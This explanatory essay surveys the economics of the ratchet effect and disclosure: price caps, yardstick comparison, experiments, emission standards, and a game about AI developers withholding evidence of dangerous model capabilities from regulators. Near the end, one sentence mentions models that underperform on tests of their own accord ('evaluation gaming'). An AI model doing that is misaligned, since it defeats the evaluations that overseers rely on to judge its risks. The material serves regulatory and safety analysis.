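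This makes separation possible. In the two-type example, a weak firm that takes the efficient firm's contract must now stay for the second period and exert an effort of 1.1 for a payment of 0.5. It loses 0.105, or 0.0945 after discounting, which is more than the 0.0755 it gained in the first period. With a continuum of types, a firm that imitates a more efficient neighbour suffers a similar loss, so G must be at least −0.9 instead of at least zero. A scheme with G equal to −0.9 satisfies both requirements.

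Fairness is still worse for the public than full commitment. As Baron explains, the regulator uses what it learns to cut the firm's later profit to the minimum, so it has to pay more at the start to get the information. The firm also invests less in reducing its costs, because it expects the regulator to take the gains. A regulator may therefore choose not to learn everything it can. It can set the same price for a wide range of possible costs, which leaves it with less information to exploit later.

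Ordinary rules of utility regulation can provide some of this protection. If companies recover the cost of their equipment over several years, and only while they stay in business, a company that leaves loses whatever it has not yet recovered. The rule works less well if the company bought the equipment with borrowed money and can default on the debt. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution entitles regulated firms to a fair return on their assets, but regulators have much freedom to decide what is fair. When a regulator changes its policy, courts mostly check whether it followed the correct procedure, and seldom whether the new policy is good.

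Legislatures sometimes prefer to stay free to change the rules. Baron gives the example of a federal law that limited automatic price adjustments for electric utilities to four years and required a review at least every two years. Fairness also works only if leaving is difficult or illegal for the firm. A company that sells software over the internet can stop serving a country much more easily than an electricity company, which cannot take its power lines with it.

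### Agents who want to look able

The same uncertainty about ability can make people work harder. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) develops a model of career concerns in which a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Neither the manager nor the employers know this ability at first. Employers compete for managers and pay each one in advance according to the output they expect, so a good year raises the manager's later wages.

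The manager therefore works hard to appear able. Employers know that managers have this incentive and allow for it when they judge results, so the effort does not fool them. The manager has to make the effort anyway, since employers would take a poor year as a sign of low ability.

A good year raises later wages less when employers already know more about a worker's ability. Suppose their initial uncertainty about ability is as large as the yearly variation caused by luck. An extra unit of output then raises the next year's wage by half a unit in the first year, but by only one eleventh of a unit in the tenth. Effort declines as ability becomes known, and would eventually fall to zero if ability never changed. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in the mathematics, but the results remained qualitatively the same.

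In Hwang's model of production targets, the superior's uncertainty also determines how much weight the first result gets, but the subordinate responds by holding back. The incentives are opposite because Holmström's employers must bid against each other for a manager who looks able, while a planner or regulator has no rival and can demand more from a firm that does well.

Laffont and Tirole note two other differences from Holmström's model. Their firm knows its own ability from the start, and their regulator can make payment depend on results, whereas Holmström's employers cannot. Laffont and Tirole leave open how much each difference matters.

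### When neither side knows how hard the job is

Firms may hold back even if they start with no private information. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, considers an employer and a worker, neither of whom knows whether a new task, such as running a new machine, is easy or hard. The employer sees the result but not the worker's effort. Bhaskar notes that the same problem can arise when a regulator deals with a new technology.

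Suppose the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. With full effort, the worker succeeds 80 percent of the time if the job is easy and 60 percent if it is hard. Without effort, the chances are 40 and 20 percent. If the worker fails, the employer, who expected full effort, puts the probability that the job is easy at 33 percent. A worker who secretly made no effort knows that this partly explains the failure, and puts the probability at 43 percent. After a success, the employer puts it at 57 percent and the worker at 67. Shirking has therefore given the worker private information. Either way, the employer thinks the job is harder than the worker does, and so offers better terms next time.

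The employer can discourage shirking by paying more for success. But a worker can respond by working harder than the employer intended, collecting the extra pay, and quitting if the employer decides the job is easy and makes the terms too demanding. Bhaskar proved that when effort can take any value between a minimum and a maximum, no contract covering only the first period will make the worker choose a level in between. Pay high enough to prevent shirking also causes overwork. The employer can get intermediate effort if both sides sign a binding contract for the two periods, so that the worker cannot quit.

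The result is surprising because an agreement made before anyone has private information usually avoids the problems that such information causes, but here it helps only if it also covers the future. Bhaskar also describes work with George Mailath on longer relationships in which the worker chooses only between high and low effort. The cost of getting high effort rises at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, until high effort is no longer worthwhile for the employer.

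### Longer relationships

Two-period models leave out the possibility of a regulator learning slowly over many years. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, studied a firm and a worker whose relationship can continue indefinitely. The worker's production costs are either low or high, and only the worker knows which. The firm offers new contracts in each period and cannot commit to later ones. If the worker refuses every contract offered in a period, the relationship ends.

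When the two sides are impatient, the firm can find out the worker's type in a limited number of periods. It offers two contracts at a time. The high-cost worker always takes the first, while the low-cost worker sometimes takes the second, which reveals the low costs. If the firm already thinks low costs are very likely, it instead offers a contract that only a low-cost worker would accept.

Patience makes it harder for the firm to learn a worker's cost. A low-cost worker who hides his type can expect to keep a rent for many years, so the firm must offer him a very large payment to reveal it. A high-cost worker would then accept that payment and quit. Gerardi and Maestri proved that above a certain level of patience, the firm cannot fully separate the two types and keep both. For example, if the best output for a high-cost worker is half the maximum, this happens once a dollar next period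 is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today.

They also considered gradual strategies, in which each contract reveals only a little about a worker's costs. As both sides become extremely patient, these strategies do not help the firm either, and only two outcomes remain. If low-cost workers are rare enough, the firm offers both types the same contract forever and learns nothing. If low-cost workers are common enough, it offers terms that drive high-cost workers away at once.

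The dividing line depends on profits. Suppose the best contract that both types would accept earns the firm $60 in each period, while the best contract for a known low-cost worker earns $100. The firm keeps both types if the probability of low costs is below 60 percent and drives out the high-cost worker if it is above. If the firm could commit, the probability would have to be higher before it drove out the high-cost worker. A firm that cannot commit therefore also harms some high-cost workers, who have nothing to hide, by driving them out when it would otherwise have kept them.

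The result changes if the worker can refuse an offer and still receive another one later. If the worker accepts bad terms, the firm may never offer better ones, which gives the worker a reason to hold out and the firm a reason to make acceptable offers. If both sides are patient enough, the firm can earn almost as much profit as it would with full commitment. But the same conditions allow many other outcomes, and the model does not predict which one will occur.

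## Price caps, competition and emission standards: remedies tried and effects measured

Even if a regulator cannot promise to permanently ignore what it learns, it may be able to promise to ignore it for a few years. Britain tried this when it sold its state-owned utilities in the 1980s. Under the older American method, rate-of-return regulation, a regulator sets prices to cover a company's costs plus a reasonable profit and revises them when profits look too high or too low. A company that cuts its costs soon has to cut its prices too, so it gains little.

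In 1983 the economist Stephen Littlechild proposed limiting British Telecom's prices instead of its profits. Under the rule, which Littlechild (2024) recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, a set of prices could rise each year by no more than inflation minus X percent. The government fixed X for several years, and until the next review the company could keep whatever it saved.

### Keeping the savings until the review

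Suppose a company finds a way to save £1 million a year permanently. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the saving is worth £10 million when the company makes the change. If a five-year price cap applies and the regulator cuts prices by the full amount when it ends, the company keeps about £3.8 million by making the change at the start of the cap, but only £0.9 million by making it at the start of the fifth year.

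The company may also be able to wait. If it has the idea at the start of the third year, using it at once earns £2.5 million before the review. Saving it for the first day of the next cap earns five years of profit, worth £2.8 million after allowing for the delay. So from the third year on, the company does better to hold the idea back, even if it would cost nothing to carry out. A fixed review date protects savings made early in the period but gives companies a reason to delay later ones.

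Regulators can soften the ratchet effect by taking the savings back slowly. The British telephone and water regulators let high profits decline over the next price-cap period instead of removing them at once. If prices fall in equal steps over five years, a saving made in the last year of the old cap is worth £2.4 million to the company instead of £0.9 million, but customers wait longer for their share.

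It is harder to establish how much effort falls before a review. In the British electricity industry, three of twelve companies invested less in the last year of their first cap than they had told the regulator to expect a year earlier. That looks more like inflated forecasts than a drop in effort. The energy economist Dieter Helm doubted the theory itself, arguing in 1993 that the companies would have cut costs even if the regulator had lowered prices early, and that leaving them alone had let them take their time.

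### A settlement reopened in 1995

The twelve companies ran the local electricity networks of England and Wales. Their first caps lasted five years from April 1990, according to their regulator, OFFER, which Littlechild headed. The government had set them generously, partly to attract buyers, and some companies could raise prices by 2.5 percentage points a year more than inflation. Profits soon exceeded forecasts. From 1992, members of parliament, consumer groups and newspapers demanded an early review. Littlechild refused, arguing that investors would want higher returns if caps could change at any time, and that companies would ask for increases whenever their costs rose.

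When the scheduled review came, the companies' plans implied no real price reduction on average. OFFER replied with the lowest conceivable figure for every cost, which implied an immediate average cut of 31 percent. Littlechild knew he could not justify all these figures, but he wanted to make the companies argue for better ones. In August 1994 he proposed cuts of 11 to 17 percent, followed by cuts of 2 percent a year in real terms, and all twelve companies accepted.

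That December a conglomerate, Trafalgar House, made a takeover bid for one of them, Northern Electric. Northern, which had gained by appearing poor to the regulator, now had to persuade its shareholders that it was rich. In February 1995 it offered them a package worth £560 million to turn down the bid. Less than five years earlier, the government had sold the whole company for about £300 million, according to the *Daily Telegraph*. The energy minister, Tim Eggar, told parliament that the bid and Northern's defence had "added substantially to the concerns" about the price control (Hansard 1995).

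On 7 March, less than four weeks before the new cap was due to start, Littlechild announced that he might tighten it. The previous November he and his staff had agreed that an early review "would damage incentives". He now thought that the public would not tolerate the settlement for five years, and that reopening it later would be worse. He needed new information to justify the decision, so he suggested to a group representing large electricity users that it make a submission. He calls this a "fig leaf". The companies' shares fell by 20 percent, and the chairman of Midlands Electricity complained that planning had become impossible. In the American trade press, Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* warned that the revision could undermine Britain's progress in protecting electricity prices from unpredictable intervention.

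The second review found no reason to change the cost forecasts. The extra cuts came mainly from a lower valuation of the companies' assets, which Littlechild could support with a ruling on a Scottish company's appeal. In July he added a cut of 10 to 13 percent for 1996, then a limit of 3 percent a year below inflation. The Independent reported that most analysts had expected 4 percent. The companies accepted again.

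Any damage the reopening did to incentives is hard to see in the companies' operating costs, which fell by about 20 percent in real terms, from about £2,830 million in 1994/95 to £2,270 million in 1997/98. Littlechild is defending his own record, but he takes these figures from a critic of the review. The revised cap still had a fixed term, which gave the companies a reason to cut costs, and managers who feared a takeover had another. Decades of state ownership had also left a great deal to cut. Costs might have fallen faster if the regulator had kept to the first settlement, but there was no similar group of companies with an unchanged cap to compare them with.

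The regulator's promise also could not bind the rest of the government. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a windfall tax on the privatised utilities, much like the tax on oil companies that Kydland and Prescott had warned about. Littlechild now thinks he should probably have arranged an early one-off payment to customers. Letting companies keep every pound they save gives them the strongest incentive in theory, but a regulator is more likely to be able to honour a promise that leaves them somewhat less.

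### Long contracts and second thoughts

A contract that the regulator cannot change without the company's consent gives better protection. But both sides may later want to change it, and a company that expects this will behave differently from the start.

The planner in the earlier example faces a productive or an unproductive firm with equal probability. It now offers a two-year contract with a choice of yearly outputs, each with its own payment. If it knew the firm was unproductive, it would ask for 10 units a year. Since it does not know, it does better to ask for only about 8.6 from a firm that says it is unproductive. A productive firm that falsely said the same could make those units more cheaply and gain about $18.40 a year, and a larger output would make the lie more profitable.

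By the end of the first year, the firm's choice has revealed its type. If the firm is unproductive, there is no longer any reason to hold its output down. Raising output to 10 units would add about $1.50 to social welfare, a gain the two sides can share, so they sign a new contract.

A productive firm can anticipate this. If it poses as unproductive, it will make $25 in the second year instead of $18.40, so the planner has to pay it about $6.60 more to reveal that it is productive. Because taxes do damage, this extra profit costs society about $3.30, more than twice what the new contract would gain with an unproductive firm. The planner would be better off if the law prevented it from renegotiating, even though nobody would object to the new contract when it was offered.

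Laffont and Tirole analysed this problem in a 1990 paper. A long contract still helps, because a firm that has shown itself to be productive can insist on the profit the contract promised. The planner can therefore get both types of firm to reveal themselves, which may be impossible with a series of one-year contracts. But the planner may prefer to learn less in the first year, so that there is less to renegotiate in the second.

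### Comparing one firm with another

A regulator that oversees several companies can set each one's terms based on the performance of the others, an approach the economist Andrei Shleifer described in 1985 as yardstick competition. If a company's price depends only on other companies' costs, its own savings don't lower that price. Even a cap based on the average cost of twelve companies of equal size, including its own, removes most of the problem, since a company that saves £1 million lowers its own cap by only about £83,000.

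In practice, companies argue that they are not comparable. Littlechild recalls that each electricity company brought statistics to show that it was among the most efficient after adjusting for its special circumstances. One used the number of criminal convictions per head to explain differences in costs. When he called all twelve together to discuss this, nobody would speak, and he gave up after ten minutes.

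The more efficient companies had less to fear from comparison. Southern Electric accepted its own terms and asked for tougher ones for the others. Eastern Electricity offered to agree early to a tough cap, which would have forced the others to follow. Littlechild declined because he had promised all twelve companies the same procedure, but he now sees great merit in settlements that a company negotiates with its customers and then brings to the regulator.

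Comparison can also make the ratchet effect worse, as Margaret Meyer and John Vickers showed in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (1997). The outcome depends on what the firms have in common. In Hwang's model of targets, a superior who is as uncertain about a subordinate's ability as about luck gives a new result a weight of one half. Now add a second subordinate, and consider two extreme cases:

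- If both have the same luck but unrelated abilities, the second result shows how much luck there was. The first subordinate's own result becomes a better guide to ability, and its weight rises to two thirds.
- If both have the same ability but unrelated luck, the second result is itself evidence about the first subordinate. The weight on the first subordinate's own result falls to one third.

If a planner applied these weights every year in Weitzman's formula, with a discount rate of 10 percent, a bonus of 100 roubles would be worth 13 roubles in the first case and 23 in the second. It would be worth 17 if the planner did not compare firms. So comparison helps most when firms share the ability that the regulator wants to know about. This may be true of two AI developers that use similar methods. Once one reports a dangerous ability, the regulator will suspect that the other has it too, so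 the second developer loses less by reporting it.

### An experiment with rivals

Competition may also change what a firm or worker loses by being found out. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested this in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2010) with 159 participants in France, mostly engineering and business students. Some played firms that owned a campus food stand, and others played able workers who rented it. A computer played the less able workers, who made up two thirds of the total.

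The worker first rented the stand for a week at a fee of 15 units and chose a high or low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's ability. It then set a fee of either 30 or 66 units for the next two weeks. An able worker earned 35 units in the first week by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. Over the next two weeks, the same worker could earn 70 units at the low fee but only 34 at the high one. An able worker who hid their ability and then paid the low fee therefore earned 92.5 units in total, compared with 69 for one who revealed it and paid the high fee.

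A firm that had learned nothing about a worker's ability could expect to earn more by charging the low fee, because less able workers would refuse the high one. The high fee of 66 was more profitable only if the firm believed the chance of an able worker was above five elevenths, and that chance was one third at the start.

Participants first played five single-round practice games, in which able workers had no reason to hide their ability. In the sessions without competition, able workers chose high output 93 percent of the time in these games, but 38 percent of the time in the first round of the 20 two-round games that followed. In other sessions, each worker could choose between two firms, or each firm between two workers.

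| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers who chose high output in the first round | 37.9% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Firms that asked the high fee after high output | 92.5% | 30.0% | 93.8% |
| Firms that asked the high fee after low output | 11.9% | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Able worker's average earnings over both rounds, in units | 80 | 104 | 44 |

Hiding nearly disappeared with either kind of competition, but for different reasons. When two firms wanted the same worker, a firm that asked for the high fee was likely to lose the worker to the other. Able workers who had revealed themselves still received at least one low offer in 174 of 180 cases. When two workers wanted the same stand, a worker who hid might not get it again. After seeing low output, firms approached the other worker first 37 percent of the time, and nearly half asked for the high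 fee anyway. Hiding was no longer profitable, and able workers earned about half of what they earned without competition.

A company that can move to another country is like the worker with two firms. It may be candid because it can leave, but only on the understanding that the regulator will make little use of what it discloses. The worker with a rival is more like a supplier bidding for a government contract, because the government can buy from someone else. Most safety regulators cannot choose among companies in this way, since they have to oversee every company that sells in their market.

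Workers also seemed to learn to hide their ability with experience. Of the 14 able workers without competition, four revealed themselves every time and nine rarely did, mainly in the early games. Charness and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that also suggest this. In 1998 Ananish Chaudhuri found little sign of the ratchet effect, perhaps because the game was complicated and participants had no story to help them follow it. In 1999 David Cooper and colleagues had Chinese students and factory managers play planners and managers for stakes that were high relative to their incomes. This experiment did find a ratchet effect, but the players took some time to learn to hide what they could do. Firms may likewise be candid with a new regulator until they see how it treats a firm that was candid.

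### Piece rates and bonus targets

Workers outside the laboratory have described learning the same lesson. In the 1930s the sociologist Stanley Mathewson interviewed people who were paid by the piece. At a large tyre factory, some had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and management cut the rate. They then deliberately earned no more than $7, although they could have made much more. Another worker said that the only protection was never to work anywhere near full capacity.

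Like Berliner's interviews, such accounts cannot show how much output is lost, because measuring the loss requires knowing what the workers could have produced. In 1999, Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck looked for the ratchet effect in farm leases by comparing cash-rent contracts with crop-share contracts. They found limited evidence of it in the crop-share leases and concluded that it could not explain why landowners and farmers chose one kind of lease over the other.

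The accounting researchers Michal Matějka, Matthias Mahlendorf and Utz Schäffer studied the targets that companies set for their executives, and warned that earlier tests of the ratchet effect can mislead. A target that rises after a good year shows only that the company learns from past results, not that anyone held back. A fall in performance after an exceptional year doesn't show holding back either, because part of an exceptional year is usually luck. A convincing test has to show that executives performed worse because they expected their targets to rise, by comparing them with similar executives who had no such worry.

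Some employers have tried to solve the problem by building a reputation for keeping their word. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, has long paid by the piece and promised not to cut a rate just because a worker earns too much from it. It reserves the right to set a new rate when the production method changes. That exception is reasonable, but it gives a worker who invents a faster method a reason to keep quiet about it.

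All of this evidence comes from workers, farmers, executives and people playing roles in an experiment, rather than from regulated companies. The British electricity case does involve regulated companies, but it is a single episode. Research on emission standards involves them too, but its two best-known studies are theoretical models, which show what car makers or factories would have reason to do, not how often they do it.

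### Standards that follow the best technology

Many pollution rules require whatever the best available equipment can achieve, so a company that develops better equipment shows that the regulator can demand more. Dennis Yao modelled this problem for the car industry in *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988). The regulator wants the strictest standard that car makers can meet at a reasonable cost, but car makers know much more about what their engineers could achieve. They can gain by spending little on research and failing to meet the standard, because the regulator may then conclude that it was too strict and relax it.

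The threat behind a strict standard is also hard to carry out. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut two of the main pollutants by 90 percent by the 1975 model year. The government was never likely to close down the industry for missing the deadline, and in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed it by a year.

California had earlier found a way to depend less on what the car makers chose to show. A 1960 state law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved two working devices. The car makers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices, all from outside suppliers, who wanted to sell them and so had no reason to claim the job was impossible. The car makers then fitted their own controls to their 1966 models. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay the development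 of pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it.

If car makers have to conspire to hold back innovation, at least one of them may be tempted to innovate anyway. Steven Puller examined this temptation in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006). When a company's innovation leads the regulator to tighten the rules for everyone, its rivals' costs rise as well as its own. If theirs rise by enough, the company gains.

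In a hypothetical market, two companies sell the same product, and its price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units they sell in total. Each unit costs either company $10 to make. If each company chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each sells 30 units and earns $900. One company then invents a cleaner process that would raise its cost to $13 a unit. If it shows the process to the regulator, the regulator will require both companies to be equally clean.

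If the rival can copy the process and also make a unit for $13, both companies' profits fall to $841, and the inventor keeps quiet. But if the rival has to spend $22 a unit to meet the same standard, its profit falls to $529, while the inventor sells 32 units and earns $1,024. The inventor will then hurry to show the regulator what it can do. In this example, it gains whenever the rival's cost per unit rises by more than twice as much as its own.

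A patent can therefore encourage disclosure, because it makes a process more expensive for rivals to copy. A rule that obliges the inventor to share the process at a low price would spread the technology faster once it was known, but would give the inventor a reason to hide it. The public also pays more when the inventor discloses the process. In the example, the price rises from $40 to $45 and total sales fall from 60 units to 55. If the rival had been able to copy the process, the price would have risen only to $42.

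A regulator that hears from a company in this position should also expect it to exaggerate how easily others could comply. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It was developing substitutes and had better prospects of selling them than most of its competitors. Its support helped governments agree on the Montreal Protocol the next year. But the scientific evidence was also growing stronger, and it is hard to know how much the prospect of new sales influenced the company.

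## When a developer gains by keeping evidence of capabilities to itself

A regulator that expects companies to hide dangerous abilities can assume the worst about every company that shows it nothing. Companies would then gain nothing by hiding, and the ratchet effect should disappear. Economists worked out this objection in 1981, mainly with sellers and buyers in mind.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. Buyers can infer that a seller who promises "at least six" has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, they can infer that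 a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

Economists use the term "verifiable disclosure" for evidence of this kind, which a seller can withhold but not fake. They use "unravelling" for the process by which people come to read silence as bad news.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a more general proof and mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator as one possible application. A salesman can always report everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it sells at least as much. This means a vague report never makes the product look worse than it is. But buyers who understand the salesman's motives are right on average, so vague reports cannot make the product look better in some cases without making it look worse in others. They therefore never make it look better either, and the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

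With AI, the process would start with the least dangerous models. Suppose models come in four equally common kinds, for which the right safeguards cost $0, $2 million, $4 million and $6 million. If no developer reported anything, the regulator would require safeguards costing the average, $3 million. Developers of the two safest kinds would then prove how safe their models were. The average for the rest would rise to $5 million, so developers facing $4 million would report too. Only developers of the most dangerous models would stay silent, so the regulator would know what kind of models they had.

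### Where unravelling stops

Grossman and Milgrom assume that buyers know the seller has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that competitors could not exploit. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

If half of all developers have no test results, disclosure no longer fully separates the four kinds of model. Developers facing costs of $0 and $2 million still disclose their results. But the silent group now includes untested models, whose safeguards are expected to cost $3 million on average. This brings the average for the whole group down to about $3.7 million, so a developer facing $4 million does better to stay silent. If only one developer in ten had no results, the average for the silent group would be higher, and only developers with the most dangerous models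 would hide their results.

Disclosure may also be costly, for example because it gives away trade secrets. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company will then disclose only news good enough to justify the cost. If every developer in the example has results but publishing them costs $1.5 million, the developers facing $4 million and $6 million stay silent. If publishing costs $2.5 million, the developer facing $2 million stays silent too. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) also describes Verrecchia's later finding that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then does them more harm. This suggests that developers can more easily withhold vague test results than precise ones.

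Unravelling also needs a company that gains by being recognised. In the model of Freixas and colleagues, the unproductive firm makes no profit whether or not it is recognised, so it would gain nothing by proving that it was unproductive. The productive firm could therefore still pass as unproductive, even if both firms had perfect evidence.

### Evidence that works in one direction

AI developers face a further obstacle, because it is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it cannot. To show that its model can break into a computer system, a developer can give experts a working attack to check. But if the model fails a test, that shows only that it could not do the task with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it. Someone else may get it to succeed with better tools or extra training.

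Even a long run of failed tests doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of failing 1,000 tests in a row, but an attacker who runs it 50,000 times can expect five successes.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar problem with an AI coding assistant. The assistant starts with a 50 percent chance of being bad, meaning that it would put security flaws into 1 percent of its work. If it passes 1,000 tests, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a bad assistant would put flaws into only one task in 10,000, passing the same tests would lower the chance only to 47.5 percent. Both calculations assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models that underperform on tests of their own accord are a separate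 problem, which *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) treats as a form of "evaluation gaming".

The difficulty is less severe for small models, because their developers can compare them with stronger ones that have been on sale for years without causing serious harm. The difficulty is greatest for the most advanced models, which worry regulators most and for which no such comparison exists.

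Grossman suggests that sellers can also offer a warranty to show quality that buyers cannot check. Covering breakdowns costs a maker of reliable cars less than a maker of unreliable ones, so buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer confident that its model was harmless could promise to pay for any damage the model caused. But the damage from a dangerous model could exceed everything its developer owned, and a developer that would go bankrupt anyway can make the same promise.

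### A disclosure game

A small game illustrates the effect of one-sided evidence. A developer has a new model that is dangerous with probability 0.5, and only the developer knows whether it is. If the model is dangerous, the developer can publish proof of what the model can do and earn $3 million from customers who want that ability. If the model is harmless, the developer has nothing to publish and cannot prove that it is harmless.

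In the next period, a dangerous model will do $10 million of harm unless the regulator acts. A strict rule costs the developer $6 million and prevents all the harm. A moderate rule costs $3 million and prevents half. Each rule costs the developer the same amount whether its model is dangerous or harmless. The regulator wants to minimize the sum of harm and compliance costs, and the developer values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today.

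If the regulator believes that the model is dangerous with probability p, its expected loss in millions of dollars is:

- strict rule: 6
- moderate rule: 3 + 5p
- no rule: 10p

All three options are worth 6 to the regulator when p is 0.6. The regulator prefers the strict rule when p is higher and no rule when p is lower. The moderate rule is never better than both others, so a regulator that is free to choose has no particular reason to use it.

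A developer that publishes proof of a dangerous ability earns $3 million but then faces the strict rule, which costs it $5.4 million in today's money, so it ends up $2.4 million worse off. If it says nothing, the regulator still believes the probability of danger is 0.5 and imposes no rule, so the developer loses nothing. The developer therefore stays silent. Half of all models then do $10 million of harm each, so the regulator's expected loss is $5 million per model.

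The regulator could do better by binding itself to apply only the moderate rule to developers that disclose. That rule costs a developer $2.7 million in today's money, so disclosing still leaves it with a gain of $0.3 million. Every developer with a dangerous model then discloses, and the regulator can safely leave the others alone. The regulator loses $8 million for each dangerous model and nothing for each harmless one, or $4 million per model on average.

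But the promise is time-inconsistent. Once the regulator has the proof, the strict rule would cost society $6 million, while the moderate rule, which would still allow half the harm, would cost $8 million. The regulator would therefore prefer to break its promise and impose the strict rule. Unless the regulator can bind itself to the promise, the developer stays silent and the loss goes back to $5 million.

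The regulator could instead threaten to impose the strict rule on four out of every nine silent developers, chosen by lot. If it could bind itself to do so, staying silent would cost a developer $2.4 million on average, the same as disclosing, so developers with dangerous models would be just willing to disclose and accept the strict rule. The expected loss would be about $4.3 million, including $1.3 million that developers with harmless models would spend on safeguards they did not need. The threat has the same weakness as the promise, because once all the dangerous models were known, the regulator would no longer want to burden the other developers.

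The result also depends on how much the developer gains from publishing. If customers would pay more than $5.4 million for the dangerous ability, the developer would publish without a promise of leniency, and leniency would only allow preventable harm. The developer would also publish without a promise if it valued a dollar in the next period at less than 50 cents today, as a company about to run out of money might.

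### When most models are dangerous

Now suppose the probability of danger is 0.7. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would impose the strict rule on all of them, so a developer with a dangerous model would rather publish and earn the $3 million. But if all such developers published, the regulator would know that the silent developers' models were harmless and would leave them alone. A developer with a dangerous model would then rather keep quiet.

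Only some developers of dangerous models disclose. Out of 100 models, 70 are dangerous and 30 are harmless. The developers of 25 of the dangerous models (about 36 percent) disclose, while the developers of the other 45 and of the 30 harmless models stay silent. A silent developer's model is therefore dangerous with probability 45/75, or 0.6. At that probability, the regulator is willing either to impose the strict rule or to do nothing, and it imposes the rule four times in nine. Developers with dangerous models then expect to lose as much by staying silent as by disclosing, so they are willing to do either.

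Harmless developers pay too. On average, silence costs them $2.4 million in today's money, and they can do nothing to avoid it.

The regulator's loss is $6 million, the same as if nobody could disclose anything and the strict rule applied to everyone. Disclosure lowers compliance costs by $2.5 million per model, and developers keep that whole benefit. Harm rises by the same amount, because one model in four is now both dangerous and unregulated.

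| | 50% of models dangerous | 70% dangerous | 90% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models whose developers disclose, without a promise | none | 36% | 83% |
| How often silence brings the strict rule | never | 4 times in 9 | 4 times in 9 |
| Regulator's loss without a promise, in $ million | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Regulator's loss with a binding promise of the moderate rule | 4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Regulator's loss if it could see which models were dangerous | 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

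Developers disclose more to a more suspicious regulator, but that regulator gains less from promising leniency. If more than three quarters of models are dangerous, it does better to impose the strict rule on everyone than to make that promise.

Unravelling stays incomplete because the evidence is one-sided. If developers with harmless models could prove this at no cost, they would all do so when 70 percent of models are dangerous. The regulator would then know that every silent developer had a dangerous model and would impose the strict rule. Developers with dangerous models would therefore publish to earn the $3 million, and the regulator's loss would fall to $4.2 million without any promise.

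A penalty for concealment can lead a developer to disclose even if the regulator doesn't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose that, in the first version of the game, concealment is discovered 30 percent of the time, soon enough for the regulator to apply the strict rule. A fine worth more than $2.6 million today would then make disclosure the better choice. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model companies that investors can sue for hiding bad news. They conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get more information to investors, although the risk of lawsuits also leads companies to disclose less good news, because investors have less reason to take silence as a sign of bad news.

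### Avoiding the results

A penalty for concealment works only against companies that know something. A company can avoid it by not finding out.

Suppose a developer does not know whether its model is dangerous but can find out with a free and perfect test. The law requires it to report the result, and the regulator can see whether it has tested. If half of all models are dangerous, a developer that tests loses $2.4 million half the time, or $1.2 million on average. A developer that doesn't test faces no rule and loses nothing. The developer therefore refuses even a free test, and the duty to report has no effect.

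If 70 percent of models are dangerous, the same duty works. The regulator would impose the strict rule on an untested model, which would cost the developer $5.4 million in today's money. Testing costs about $1.7 million on average, so the developer tests, and the regulator's loss falls from $6 million to $4.2 million.

The regulator can get the same result in the first case by committing in advance to a small extra requirement for untested models. Any requirement that would cost an untested model's developer more than about $1.3 million in the next period is enough. Every developer would then test, so none would have to pay it. Without this commitment, the regulator would put the probability that an untested model is dangerous at 0.5 and impose no extra requirement.

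Economists have studied this choice mainly for companies selling to consumers. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers sellers who can test their products at no cost. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) adds testing costs that differ between firms and asks whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure does more good for consumers and firms. In this model, each firm decides whether to find out how much harm its product will do. Under voluntary disclosure, firms announce favourable results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers become wary of silence but cannot distinguish firms with bad results from firms that did not test.

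A duty to disclose gives buyers better information about products that firms have tested, but it makes firms less willing to test. In a simplified example where every firm pays the same for a test, a firm earns $25 million if buyers know its product is safe, $9 million if they know it is dangerous, and $16 million if they know it is untested. The product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, so when disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests earns $17 million on average before paying for the test. That is $1 million more than it would earn without testing, so it will pay at most $1 million for a test.

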